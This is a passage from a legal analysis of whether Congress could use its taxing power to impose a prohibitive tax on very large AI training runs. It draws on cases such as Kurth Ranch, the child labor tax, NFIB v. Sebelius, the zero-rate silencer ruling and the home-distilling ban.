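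The Court held, five to four, that the tax punished the Kurths a second time for the same offense, which the Fifth Amendment's Double Jeopardy Clause forbids. Montana clearly had the power to punish drug possession, so the case was not about the limits of the taxing power. It still matters for a federal tax because the Court had to explain what made Montana's tax a punishment.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a high rate and an obvious wish to deter people were not enough to make the tax a penalty. He relied more on the state having taxed only people it had arrested for a crime, for possessing drugs it had already confiscated. He contrasted the drug tax with taxes on cigarettes, which governments tax heavily but allow people to buy, partly for the revenue. Such reasons "vanish when the taxed activity is completely forbidden", he wrote, because the government could raise the same money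 by increasing the fine.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied in dissent that the state had to wait for an arrest because drug dealers do not volunteer tax returns. He also noted that the tax on the Kurths' higher-quality marijuana was only 80 percent of its value. Congress could make little use of the first argument to defend a tax on AI training, because a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips is far easier to find than a marijuana grower. Congress could collect the tax without waiting for a prosecution.

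### Banning and taxing the same training run

If Congress banned training above 10^26 FLOP and also charged violators a large sum per FLOP, a court would probably call the charge a penalty under *Constantine* because only lawbreakers would owe it. The penalty could be valid if the ban was valid under the Commerce Clause, but it would do little that an ordinary fine could not. If the government had already convicted a developer, *Kurth Ranch* might also prevent it from collecting the charge in a separate case.

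If a court found that the ban went beyond the commerce power, the charge would fail too and could not serve as a backup, because Congress would have no power left to support it as a penalty.

Congress could try to separate the tax from a ban by taxing all large training runs at the same rate, whether or not they were legal. The tax would then resemble the $25 tax that Constantine validly owed, which Roberts wrote applies even to a business that federal law prohibits. But in *Kurth Ranch*, Stevens thought it significant that the same government had both banned and taxed the activity. In most of the earlier cases, he noted, one government had taxed what another had banned. If Congress banned every run that it taxed, all the taxpayers would be lawbreakers, as they were in Montana. A ban by California alone would cause much less difficulty for a federal tax, because developers in other states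 would still owe the tax on legal training.

A tax that applied only if a court struck down the ban would be safer, because training would then be legal under federal law whenever the tax was due. Even then, a developer would compare it to the child labor tax, which Congress passed after the Court struck down its earlier child labor law in *Hammer*. The government's best answer would be that the child labor tax copied a code of conduct from the earlier law, while a tax per FLOP would need only a count of operations.

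### Why the margarine tax survived

Taft had to explain why *McCray* did not also protect the child labor tax. The margarine law taxed a product by the pound sold, and Taft answered that it did not use a heavy charge to enforce detailed rules for running a business.

Taft's distinction between a tax and a penalty is less clear than he made it sound. A margarine maker could avoid the higher rate by leaving out the dye, much as a furniture company could avoid the child labor tax by not hiring children. Taft also did not say whether a fixed charge for each day a child worked would have been a tax, if the law had made no exception for employers who did not know a worker was underage and had not provided for labor inspectors.

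Cushman finds a clearer rule in the work of Thomas Reed Powell, a law professor who wrote about the decisions at the time. Under this rule, a so-called tax is a penalty if people owe it for departing from a detailed, specified course of conduct and it is heavy enough to make them generally change what they do. Margarine makers faced a heavy charge but no detailed code, and so would AI developers under a prohibitive tax on operations alone. "Do not train above 10^26 FLOP" is hardly a detailed rule, though developers could reply that it is still a rule of conduct.

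The votes are evidence against the view that the Justices struck down the tax simply because they disliked child labor laws. Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes, Joseph McKenna and Brandeis had voted to uphold the direct ban in *Hammer*, yet they joined Taft in striking down the tax. Brandeis told Taft it was a "very good opinion." The historian Alexander Bickel suspected that Brandeis had kept quiet about his real views to stay on good terms with Taft, but another historian, Stephen Wood, thought that Brandeis and Holmes had meant their votes.

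### How the distinction faded

Child labor campaigners could have asked Congress for a new tax without the features that Taft had criticized. According to Cushman, they thought this was hopeless and unsuccessfully sought a constitutional amendment instead. He takes their reaction as evidence that people in the 1920s read the decision broadly, and that small changes to the tax would not have saved it. That is plausible, but no court ever ruled on a revised version, and Cushman considers it possible, though unlikely, that the campaigners gave up too easily.

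The Court did not abandon *McCray* in the meantime. In 1932 it declined to hear a challenge to a tax on ticket scalpers, who owed half of anything they charged above the printed price plus 75 cents. Declining a case sets no precedent, so *Sonzinsky*, the 1937 decision on firearms dealers, is better evidence. Three Justices from the 1922 majority were still on the Court and joined Stone's opinion. It distinguished the child labor tax, which came with a code of conduct, and left the 1922 decision in place.

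The distinction lost most of its practical importance when the Court expanded the commerce power. It overruled *Hammer* in 1941, and in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) it let Congress limit even the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm. But the child labor tax decision remained good law, and Stevens relied on it in *Kurth Ranch*.

A year later, in *Lopez*, the Court began to limit the commerce power again, which gave lawyers a reason to revive the distinction between taxes and penalties. In 2012 the Court used Taft's list of features again to decide whether Congress could charge people for not having health insurance.

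## What did the Supreme Court decide about the health insurance mandate?

Starting in 2014, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012), five U.S. Supreme Court Justices concluded that the Commerce Clause did not let Congress order people to buy insurance. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only one of those five to do so, joined the other four Justices in upholding the payment as a tax.

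*NFIB* would help Congress defend a moderate tax on AI training much more than a prohibitive one. Roberts upheld the payment for going without insurance partly because many people could sensibly choose to pay it.

### Why the commerce argument failed

Florida and 12 other states sued on the day the President signed the act, and 13 more states joined them later. A federal trial court struck down the whole act, but an appeals court struck down only the mandate. The government had argued that the payment was a tax, but according to Cushman no lower court upheld the mandate on that ground.

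The government mainly relied on the Commerce Clause. It argued that uninsured people still get sick, and that when they can't pay, the cost ends up in everyone else's premiums. Roberts replied that Congress can regulate only commerce that already exists, and going without insurance is not commerce. The government also argued that nearly everyone needs medical care eventually, but Roberts did not think a prediction about someone's future conduct let Congress control what that person did today. On the government's reasoning, he wrote, Congress could make people buy almost anything.

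Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito reached the same conclusion in a joint dissent. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have upheld the mandate under the Commerce Clause.

This holding does not by itself protect AI developers from a ban, because training is an activity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that even the mandate's challengers accepted that Congress can regulate existing economic activity. Congress can make a car company install seat belts, and it could similarly impose safety rules on companies that choose to train large models. The holding would matter more if Congress ordered companies that train nothing to buy AI insurance.

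The Congressional Research Service also gives reasons to read the holding narrowly. The Justices treated the mandate as novel, and only Thomas suggested abandoning the Court's earlier Commerce Clause decisions.

### Reading a command as a tax

Roberts thought the mandate read most naturally as a command. Congress had written that people "shall" have coverage and that those without it would owe a "penalty". Read as a command, the mandate was unconstitutional. But courts are supposed to choose a constitutional reading of a statute if one is "fairly possible". So Roberts considered the government's other reading, under which Congress was taxing people for going without insurance, much as it taxes them for buying gasoline.

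The word "penalty" did not rule out this reading. The Court looks at what a charge does, and it had already upheld charges under other names, including the "licenses" of the 1860s and a surcharge on shipments of nuclear waste. The same rule had counted against Congress in the child labor case, *Drexel*, where calling the charge a "tax" did not save it. If labels decided such cases, Congress could enlarge its constitutional powers by changing a word. (The label did matter under the Anti-Injunction Act, because that act is only a statute.)

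In practice the payment looked a lot like a tax. People paid it with their income tax returns, and the money went to the Treasury. The amount depended on income, filing status and number of dependents, and people who earned too little to have to file a return owed nothing.

For 2016, Congress set the payment at 2.5 percent of household income, with a minimum of $695 a year. Congress capped it at the average yearly premium for a plan that covered 60 percent of the cost of ten kinds of care, according to the edited opinion in Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*. Roberts estimated that someone earning $35,000 would owe about $60 for each month without insurance, and someone earning $100,000 about $200. A qualifying policy would cost about $400 a month, so they would owe about 15 percent and 50 percent of the price of insurance, respectively. On these figures, the cap would apply above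 an income of roughly $200,000.

Roberts cited official estimates that about four million people a year would pay, and that the payments would raise about $4 billion a year by 2017. That is around $1,000 per payer.

### The three features from the child labor case

Roberts accepted that *Drexel* was still good law, so he had to explain how this payment differed from the child labor tax. He compared them on three points.

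Roberts first considered the size of the charge. The child labor tax took a tenth of a company's yearly profit however small its violation, which he called an "exceedingly heavy burden". The insurance payment was usually far below the price of insurance and could never exceed it. He wrote that paying it instead of buying insurance might often be "a reasonable financial decision". He acknowledged that Congress wanted to push people into buying insurance, but he did not think this stopped the payment from being a tax, since governments also tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

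The Court also noted that the insurance payment, unlike the child labor tax, was due whatever people knew or intended. The dissenters considered this a feeble argument, because legislatures also impose many fines without requiring proof of intent. They seem right that the lack of a knowledge requirement is only weak evidence of a tax, even though having one suggests a penalty.

Finally, the Court considered how the payment was collected. Labor Department officials had helped enforce the child labor tax, while the IRS alone collected the insurance payment. Congress had also barred the IRS from prosecuting people who didn't pay or seizing their property by levy.

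Congress could easily draft a compute tax to match the second and third features. A developer would owe the tax on each FLOP regardless of what it knew or intended, and the IRS would collect the tax. Congress would probably want to allow prosecutions and levies, since a company that owed billions might otherwise refuse to pay. Allowing them shouldn't turn the tax into a penalty, because the government can also prosecute people who evade ordinary income tax, and in *Sonzinsky* the Court upheld a criminal conviction for failing to pay the tax on firearms dealers.

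Matching the size of the insurance payment would be harder. Suppose a developer expects to make $2 billion from a training run before tax. Paying a $300 million tax could be a reasonable financial decision, as it was for the person who owed 15 percent of the price of insurance. If the tax were $3 billion, the developer would lose money by training, and Congress would have set the rate for that purpose.

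Roberts did not discuss another feature of the child labor tax. Taft had objected that Congress used the tax to enforce a detailed code of conduct, and the Congressional Research Service considers this arguably the closest similarity between that tax and the mandate. It suggests that courts may now care less about the rules behind a charge than about its size and how the government collects it. This would help a tax that gave credits for following safety rules more than a plain tax on operations, which has no such code.

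### A lawful choice

Roberts also addressed the definition of a penalty as punishment for an unlawful act. He concluded that going without insurance need not be unlawful, because the only legal consequence was the payment. The government agreed that anyone who paid had fully complied with the law.

He found support in the estimate that four million people a year would pay the tax rather than buy insurance. If going without insurance were illegal, he reasoned, Congress would have been troubled by that number. Congress apparently tolerated it, so it probably did not think it was creating "four million outlaws". The legal news site JD Supra quotes his conclusion that the only unlawful course was to "not buy health insurance and not pay the resulting tax."

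Roberts thought this choice also limited the taxing power. When Congress regulates conduct under the Commerce Clause, it can enforce its commands with prison sentences. A tax only requires people to pay money, and it leaves them "a lawful choice to do or not do a certain act" if they are willing to pay.

If a developer pays the training tax, federal law must therefore impose no further consequence, such as the loss of a federal charter or a court order to stop. Under Roberts's generous reading, a court might uphold a fine with no other consequence as a tax, but a drafter who wants a tax has no reason to risk calling it a fine.

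### The joint dissent

The four dissenters thought Roberts had rewritten the statute. Congress had said that people "shall" have insurance and had called the payment a penalty eighteen times. It had also exempted some people from the payment but not from the mandate, which made little sense if the mandate was only the payment. The government said that people who paid were obeying the law, but the dissenters dismissed this as a self-serving position taken for the lawsuit.

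The dissenting justices accepted that the Court had sometimes found a tax so heavy that it was really a penalty. But they wrote that it had never held that a penalty for breaking the law was "so trivial as to be in effect a tax."

Most of this disagreement was about how Congress had written the mandate. The dissenters said the issue was whether Congress had framed the provision as a tax, not whether it could have. Congress could avoid that objection by explicitly framing a charge on AI training as a tax.

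Cushman recounts that two appeals court judges had already made similar points. Judge Jeffrey Sutton thought Congress could have raised everyone's taxes and given a credit to people with insurance. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court in 2018, thought the payment would be valid under the firearms and marijuana cases if going without insurance was lawful. He read those cases as allowing taxes meant to regulate, at least if they raise some revenue. His view is encouraging for a training tax that some developers would pay, but he was not considering a charge that nobody would pay.

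### Cushman's criticism

Cushman thinks that Roberts did not really distinguish the child labor tax, and that the Court may have overruled *Drexel* without saying so.

He objects that the child labor tax was less prohibitive than Roberts assumed. The government collected about $24,000 from it in the year to June 1921, more than five times what firearms dealers paid in 1935 under the tax upheld in *Sonzinsky*. In the year to June 1922, it collected only $9.43 from all of Tennessee. The tax fell on net profit, so the owners of a small company could reduce it by paying themselves larger salaries. Census takers still found 7,191 children under 16 working in mining in 1920, down from 18,090 in 1910. Tougher state laws may explain part of the fall.

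The insurance payment may also have been more coercive than Roberts thought. For people at the cap, it would equal the average price of a policy, which the IRS put at $20,000 for a family in one example. A family that owed this much would have little reason to pay the government and get nothing back when it could spend the same money on insurance.

Cushman also estimates how many people the payment might influence. A study by the Urban Institute, a research organization, found that 18.2 million uninsured people would have to buy insurance or pay. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected 3.9 million to pay. That leaves up to 14.3 million people, or 79 percent, who might buy insurance. The number influenced by the payment would be lower, because some people would neither buy nor pay, and subsidies would help many of those who did buy. Still,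 the Court may have upheld a charge that changed the behavior of most people subject to it. The parties did not present these figures to the Justices, so the decision is not a precedent for that level of deterrence.

The "lawful choice" argument was not new either. In the child labor case, Solicitor General James Beck argued for the government that a manufacturer was free to employ children if it paid the tax, and he lost. Cushman concludes that a charge can be a penalty even if the conduct is legal, and that Roberts took his definition of a penalty from a case about double punishment, where this problem did not arise.

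Cushman argues that the insurance law also had a detailed code, the feature Roberts left out. Congress required policies bought on the open market to cover ten categories of care, so an uninsured person who bought one could not satisfy the mandate with less. He imagines a law that lets people buy partial coverage but taxes them $2,000 for each missing category, which would look like a charge for departing from a detailed set of rules. In his view, the actual law did much the same by making people buy all ten categories or pay.

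The best reply builds on an argument by the law professor Gillian Metzger, whom Cushman quotes. She reads the old cases as striking down high charges that forced people to follow detailed rules Congress had no power to make. Most people owed much less than the price of insurance, so the payment was not high in this sense. The ten categories were rules for insurance policies, which Congress could regulate under the Commerce Clause. The child labor tax, by contrast, enforced rules the Court had just said Congress could not impose.

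This reply seems to answer the point about the code, but not the one about people at the cap, who could have argued that the charge was a penalty as applied to them. Cushman thinks it conceivable that Roberts would have agreed. Cushman also argues persuasively that the three features do not fully explain the 1922 decision. Still, lower courts have to follow Roberts's account of that decision, under which the size of a charge matters.

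### What a court would still have to decide

After *NFIB*, a developer could not defeat a training tax just by showing that Congress wanted less training or had no power to ban it. Congress can use a tax to discourage conduct it cannot forbid, and the name of the charge does not settle whether it is a tax.

The Court expressly left open how heavy a charge can be before it stops being a tax and becomes a punishment. It did not need to decide, because it thought the insurance payment was valid even under its narrowest past readings of Congress's taxing power. Roberts also repeated Justice Holmes's warning that the power to tax "is not the power to destroy while this Court sits."

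A developer would quote that line against a prohibitive tax and argue that a choice is not real if one option costs more than any company could earn from it. The government would answer that Roberts wrote of a *lawful* choice, and that a developer facing a ruinous tax may still legally pay it and train. Both sides could find support in his opinion, since he asked both whether people could legally pay and whether paying made financial sense. The insurance payment passed both tests, so he did not have to decide how to treat a charge that people may legally pay but that makes no financial sense to pay.

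The government could add that Roberts did not overrule the older cases, including *McCray*, the margarine case. He cited *Sonzinsky* with approval and noted that in recent decades the Court had usually declined to look closely at the regulatory effect of taxes that raise revenue. Despite those cases, the size of a training tax probably still matters, because all nine Justices in *NFIB* joined opinions accepting that a charge could be too heavy to count as a tax.

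Roberts inferred from the estimate of four million payers that Congress was willing to let people go without insurance and pay. A similar estimate would be hard to produce for a prohibitive training tax. If the official estimate was that no developer would pay, a court could infer that Congress was unwilling to let developers train and pay. The tax would also raise no money, and Roberts had called producing at least some revenue "the essential feature of any tax". The mandate itself later had the same revenue problem, when Congress cut the payment to zero.

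## Must the tax raise revenue?

A federal tax has to raise some money, though it can be very little. A charge with a rate of zero raises none, and most federal judges who have ruled on the question have said such a charge is no longer a tax. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a charge with a high rate is still a tax if nobody pays it. That question matters more than the zero-rate one for a prohibitive training tax, which would raise nothing if it worked perfectly.

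### Where the requirement comes from

The Constitution lets Congress tax in order to pay the country's debts and provide for its defense and "general Welfare". Justice Alito argued in a 2021 dissent that a charge that raises no money can't pay for any of these. He also cited Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary, which defined "lay" as to impose and "collect" as to gather money from debtors. Roberts had earlier written in *NFIB* that raising some revenue is the essential feature of a tax.

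The requirement that a tax raise revenue also limits what Congress can do with the taxing power. Congress may attach rules to a tax to help collect it, such as requiring registration and tax returns. If it could attach the same rules to a tax of zero dollars, it could regulate almost anything.

Courts have never asked for much money, and the few thousand dollars a year from firearms dealers was enough in *Sonzinsky*.

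### The insurance mandate at zero dollars

In December 2017 Congress cut the payment for going without health insurance to $0, starting in 2019, but kept the sentence saying that people "shall" have insurance. Texas, other states and two individuals sued, arguing that the mandate had lost its constitutional basis.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1 in *Texas v. United States* (2019). The majority reasoned that Roberts could read the mandate as a tax because it raised money, which it no longer did. It was now a command to buy insurance, which five Justices had already said the Commerce Clause could not support. Judge Carolyn King dissented, arguing that people could now ignore the mandate without consequence and that Congress does not exceed its powers by passing a law that does nothing.

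In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's judgment without settling this disagreement or rejecting the lower court's reasoning about taxes. Seven Justices held that the challengers had no standing to sue, because no official could take any action against a person who ignored the mandate. Alito and Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented and would have held that Congress cannot use the taxing power to impose a tax of zero.

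King's argument works only if the law does nothing, so it would not help the government defend a zero tax that came with registration rules and prison sentences, as the tax on silencers did from 2026.

### Machine guns after 1986

In May 1986 Congress banned the possession of newly made machine guns, with some exceptions. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which administers the National Firearms Act, then stopped registering new machine guns for people covered by the ban and refused their $200 tax payments. Prosecutors still charged people under the National Firearms Act with making machine guns without registering them or paying the tax.

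In *United States v. Rock Island Armory, Inc.* (1991), Judge Michael Mihm dismissed charges of this kind against an Illinois gun maker and a co-defendant, David Reese. He reasoned that registering a new machine gun no longer served any revenue purpose once the government refused to accept the tax. He concluded that Congress had either implicitly repealed the registration rules for these guns or left those rules without constitutional support. The Justice Department told the Senate's legal counsel that it would not appeal. Halbrook, who later wrote the history of the act, was one of Reese's lawyers.

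The appeals courts disagreed about the effect of the government's refusal. In *United States v. Dalton* (1992), the Tenth Circuit threw out a conviction because the government could not fairly punish someone for failing to register a gun that it refused to register. The Fourth Circuit upheld a conviction the same year in *United States v. Jones*. It reasoned that people could obey both laws by not dealing in new machine guns, and that the taxing power still supported the older law.

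The defendant in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994) relied on *Rock Island Armory* and *Dalton* before the Fifth Circuit and lost. The majority adopted the reasoning in *Jones* and said that ATF still had the authority to tax illegal machine guns, so the act could rest on the "preserved, but unused, power to tax". It said the act could also rest on the commerce power.

*Ardoin*'s reasoning is easier to defend when officials choose not to collect a tax than when Congress has set the rate at zero. The $200 tax on machine guns stayed in the statute, so ATF could have begun collecting it again without a new law. If the rate is zero, officials have nothing to collect unless Congress raises it.

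### Silencers at zero dollars

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, created that situation. From January 2026, it cut the $200 taxes on making and transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and a group of unusual concealable weapons to $0. It kept the $200 rate for machine guns and "destructive devices", as well as the annual tax of $500 or $1,000 on businesses. The registration rules also stayed, because Senate rules on budget bills had blocked their repeal.

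So a buyer of an untaxed silencer still had to give ATF fingerprints and a photograph and wait for its approval. Breaking the rules was punishable by up to ten years in prison. Gun-rights groups and manufacturers sued on the day Trump signed the law, and 15 states joined them.

On August 5, 2026, Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the plaintiffs in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. He held that the registration rules had been valid because they helped the government collect the making and transfer taxes. With those taxes at zero, he reasoned, the rules no longer helped collect any revenue and so had no basis in the taxing power.

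The government replied that registration still helped it collect the annual tax on gun businesses. If ATF saw one person transferring many silencers, for example, it might discover an unlicensed dealer who owed the tax. Hendrix gave three main reasons for rejecting this:

- The annual tax had its own registration rule, which nobody had challenged.
- Between 2016 and 2020, licensed manufacturers had made 87.5 percent of the silencers and 98.5 percent of the short-barreled shotguns. In his view this left only a small share of cases in which the forms might reveal someone evading the tax.
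- In 2025 ATF turned down 691 applications because of problems with the annual tax, out of about 2.2 million transfers of weapons covered by the act. That is roughly 3 in every 10,000.

The last comparison is a little unfair to the government. The number of rejected applications doesn't show how many dealers paid the tax because they knew ATF would check. But Hendrix also objected more broadly that if Congress taxed grocers $1 a year, the government's theory would let it demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted to buy broccoli, just to make sure no grocer was evading the tax.

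The same objection would apply if Congress charged AI developers a small annual fee and set the tax on each training run at zero. On Hendrix's reasoning, the fee could support rules for identifying developers, but probably not a requirement to report every run in detail.

### Could the commerce power have saved registration?

Most silencers are commercial products, and companies ship them across state lines. The plaintiffs had challenged every application of the registration rules, so the government needed to show only that some applications were valid. If Hendrix had considered the Commerce Clause, the government would have had a good chance of winning on interstate sales alone.

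Hendrix refused to consider the commerce power because he thought Congress had not used it. The National Firearms Act's registration rules were in the tax code, under headings about taxes, and did not mention interstate commerce. Two other provisions of the act did mention commerce or imports, which suggested to him that Congress had left commerce out of the rest on purpose. Congress had also passed a separate gun law under the Commerce Clause in 1938. Hendrix acknowledged in a footnote that courts in 1934 would almost certainly have struck down the National Firearms Act if Congress had presented it as a regulation of commerce, so Congress had a good reason not to do so.

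This is hard to reconcile with *Woods*, the 1948 rent control case in which the Supreme Court said that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress names. Hendrix accepted that Congress need not name a power, but he read *Woods* to mean that a court must still be able to tell which power Congress used. He noted that the *Woods* Court had found it plain that Congress was using its war power. That finding doesn't show that the Court would have struck down the rent law if Congress had been relying on some other power.

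*NFIB* is a bigger problem for Hendrix. Congress had included findings in the Affordable Care Act about how the insurance mandate affected interstate commerce, yet Roberts upheld the mandate under the taxing power. Hendrix answered that Roberts had first found a tax reading "fairly possible" based on how the payment worked. The government could make a similar argument for registration, because a rule that controls the sale of a manufactured product works like a regulation of commerce whatever part of the code it is in.

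Hendrix had some support. In a 1999 case about whether people could sue states for infringing patents, the Supreme Court refused to consider a power that Congress had not invoked, because Congress had explicitly relied on others. But that case concerned the states' immunity from lawsuits, and the Court requires Congress to be unusually clear on that subject. Judge Jacques Wiener also argued in his *Ardoin* dissent that judges take over Congress's job when they change which constitutional power a law rests on. Hendrix preferred that view to the majority's remark about commerce, which he treated as a nonbinding aside. He added that *Lopez*, the 1995 case on guns near schools, had since changed the law.

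Wiener's concern is serious, because Congress might have written a narrower law if it had been thinking about commerce. But Hendrix's refusal seems the weakest part of the decision. A higher court could accept everything he wrote about revenue and still uphold registration for interstate sales.

### Why no higher court reviewed the ruling

The Supreme Court had limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), so Hendrix protected only the plaintiffs, their members and customers who dealt with them. His order still covered many people because it included future members of the gun groups, and a basic membership in Gun Owners of America costs $25, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*.

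The Justice Department did not appeal. Many of its lawyers had recommended doing so, but Trump ordered the department not to, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*. On October 9, the government stopped enforcing the registration rules for the untaxed weapons against anyone, according to Associated Press' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). ATF's director, Rob Cekada, said he wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules. ATF still processes applications from people in about 15 states whose own laws require federal registration, and the federal rules for machine guns have not changed.

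A ruling by one trial judge does not bind other judges. Two similar lawsuits were pending in Missouri and Kentucky in August, and the Justice Department had defended the act in both (Diaz 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). Now that the government has stopped enforcing the rules, those courts may have little left to decide.

The same could happen to a training tax under a president who disliked it. A court order limited to the plaintiffs would also matter more for AI than for guns, because so few companies can afford the largest training runs that if all of them sued and won, no one would be left to tax.

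### A positive rate that nobody pays

Congress would set a prohibitive training tax at a very high rate and expect developers to avoid it. The closest existing example is an excise tax in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which let Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs. A manufacturer that refuses to negotiate, or rejects Medicare's final price, owes the tax on its sales of that drug.

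The statute sets the excise as a share of the price and the tax combined, which makes the rates look lower than they are. If the share is *r* and the price before tax is *p*, the tax is *p* × *r* / (1 − *r*). For a drug priced at $100 before tax, this gives:

| Days of noncompliance | Tax as a share of price plus tax | Tax on a $100 drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 65% | $186 |
| 91 to 180 | 75% | $300 |
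| 181 to 270 | 85% | $567 |
| After 270 | 95% | $1,900 |

The Internal Revenue Service softened this somewhat in 2023. If a manufacturer bills $100 without listing the tax separately, the agency will treat the $100 as including the tax, so the manufacturer would owe between $65 and $95 and keep the rest. Few companies could make money on those terms either. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, expected the excise to raise nothing. The manufacturers of the first 25 drugs that Medicare selected all agreed to negotiate, so none owed the tax.

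In 2025 the Second and Third Circuits rejected manufacturers' constitutional claims against the program, largely because companies do not have to sell to Medicare. Novartis argued that the excise was an excessive fine, but the Third Circuit held that the Anti-Injunction Act prevented it from deciding this before anyone had paid. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit had revived a suit in which a group of infusion clinics makes the same argument. None of these rulings decided whether Congress can use its taxing power to impose an excise that nobody is expected to pay.

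Even if courts uphold the excise, the ruling would give a training tax only limited support. The government can also defend the excise under Congress's spending power, as a condition of participating in Medicare. It could not make that argument for a tax on a developer that trains a model without federal funds.

A positive rate probably satisfies the revenue requirement even if nobody pays. A developer that trained a taxed model would owe money, while a person who transferred an untaxed silencer owed nothing. Requiring actual payment would also have odd results. If no firearms dealer had paid the tax in 1936, it would have become invalid that year, and might have become valid again when a new dealer opened a shop.

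A developer could counter that Roberts described a tax as something that produces revenue, not something that might, and that Congress knew from an official estimate that nobody would pay. Even if a court held that the tax met the revenue requirement, it could still use that estimate as evidence that the charge was a penalty.

### Drafting for revenue

Congress could reduce this risk by making sure that someone pays the tax. It could, for example, charge $1 million per 10^25 FLOP on the first 10^26 FLOP of a training run, and a prohibitive rate on every operation beyond that. A developer that used as much compute as the largest Llama 3.1 model required, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would owe $3.8 million. Ten such runs a year would bring in $38 million, far more than the firearms dealer tax ever raised in the 1930s.

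Congress should write the compute tax as one tax with a rising rate. Stone treated the two firearms taxes in *Sonzinsky* separately, and Hendrix would not use the annual tax to justify rules attached to the transfer tax. If Congress wrote the lower and higher rates as separate taxes, a court might decide that only the lower one raised revenue. A single schedule would look more like the margarine tax, which had a low rate for white margarine and a high rate for yellow. A developer could still argue that the low rate was only for show, so it would help if the official estimate also included a few runs above 10^26 FLOP.

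The law should also state that Congress is relying on both the taxing power and the commerce power. This matters more under Hendrix's approach than under *Woods* alone, but a statement naming both powers might not satisfy a judge who looks at how each provision works. Congress could therefore put the tax in the tax code and use a separate section to require developers to report large training runs in or affecting interstate commerce. If a later Congress cut the tax to zero, the government could still require those reports from commercial developers. The tax itself should not refer to commerce, since volunteers who never sell their model could otherwise argue that they don't owe the tax.

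## What controls may Congress attach to a tax?

Congress may attach rules to a tax if the rules help the government identify who owes it, calculate the amount, or collect it. A training tax would need several such rules. Developers would have to register and report each training run, and tax officials would need meters on the chips and access to the data centers.

Courts would probably accept those rules, but they would be more skeptical if Congress let officials refuse permission for a training run, or allowed it only in certain buildings. A rule about buildings would resemble the federal ban on distilling liquor at home. Two appeals courts disagreed about that ban in April 2026, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it.

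### Order forms for narcotics

The traditional test comes from *United States v. Doremus* (1919). The Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914 required doctors and dealers who handled opium or coca products to register with the tax authorities and pay $1 a year. With some exceptions, they could transfer the drugs only in return for an official order form. Doremus, a Texas doctor, had registered and paid but sold 500 heroin tablets to an addict without a form. A trial judge dismissed the charges because he did not consider the order-form rule a revenue measure.

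The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Day wrote that such a rule needs only "some reasonable relation to the exercise of the taxing authority". The forms kept the trade visible to tax officials and made it harder for unregistered sellers to obtain drugs and resell them untaxed. Congress could use the rule even if it also wanted to reduce addiction.

This is a lenient test. A tax of $1 supported rules far more burdensome than the tax itself. Some of those rules blocked sales altogether, since an addict could not get an order form for his own use, however much tax he was willing to pay. If *Doremus* were the only authority, a training tax could probably carry quite strict controls.

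### The liquor tax and the home still

Congress taxes distilled spirits at $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol). The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the extensive controls that accompany this tax. Distillers must register their stills, get a permit, and build their equipment so that nobody can remove spirits before officials have calculated the tax. They must also give keys to tax officials, who may enter at any hour to inspect the plant and take inventory.

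Federal law also bans distilling in certain places, including homes, the sheds and yards connected to them, and boats. A violator can go to prison for up to five years. Congress passed the first version in 1866 and another in 1868, when the liquor tax was close to collapse. The rate had risen from 20 cents a gallon in 1862 to $2 in 1865, according to the National Law Review (2026), and a congressional report estimated that at least seven-eighths of spirits escaped the tax. On that estimate, the government collected an average of at most 25 cents a gallon. Congress cut the rate to 50 cents in 1868, which would also bring in an average of 25 cents a gallon if distillers paid tax on only half their output.

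A prohibitive training tax would create a similar temptation to cheat, but Congress could not reduce that temptation by cutting the rate without abandoning its goal of stopping the training. The tax would therefore rely on controls even more than the liquor tax does.

### Judge Jones's case against the ban

In *McNutt v. Department of Justice*, decided on April 10, 2026, a unanimous Fifth Circuit panel held that Congress had no power to ban home distilling. Scott McNutt already distills fuel alcohol under a federal permit, in a shed 261 feet from his house, and wanted to make liquor to drink. He sued with the Hobby Distillers Association and three of its other members. The Department of Justice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) includes Judge Edith Jones's full opinion for the panel.

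Jones began with the Taxing Clause, which in her view lets Congress demand only money, and the ban on home distilling required no payment. *NFIB* describes a tax as leaving people free to act if they pay, but a home distiller could only give up the hobby or risk prison.

She then concluded that the Necessary and Proper Clause could not support the ban as a way to collect the liquor tax, because the ban prevents people from making spirits that the government could have taxed. A licensing rule is different, she wrote, because it lets people distill if they pay. The government could license home stills and punish owners who cheated. It could also tax each distillery on its capacity, a method Congress had considered before the 1868 act.

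Jones relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling lamp oil mixed with naphtha. The government had argued that the ban would increase sales of other, taxed lamp oils, but the Court found that connection too remote. However, the Court also contrasted the oil ban with the rules for distillers, which applied to the taxed product itself. Jones replied that no tax is due on spirits that the distilling ban prevents people from making. This is the weakest step in her opinion, because the tax is due on any spirits as soon as they exist, wherever the still is.

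She worried more broadly that the government's theory had no limit. Under that theory, Congress could forbid home businesses or remote work to prevent tax evasion, because any activity at home might conceal something taxable.

### Judge Kethledge's case for it

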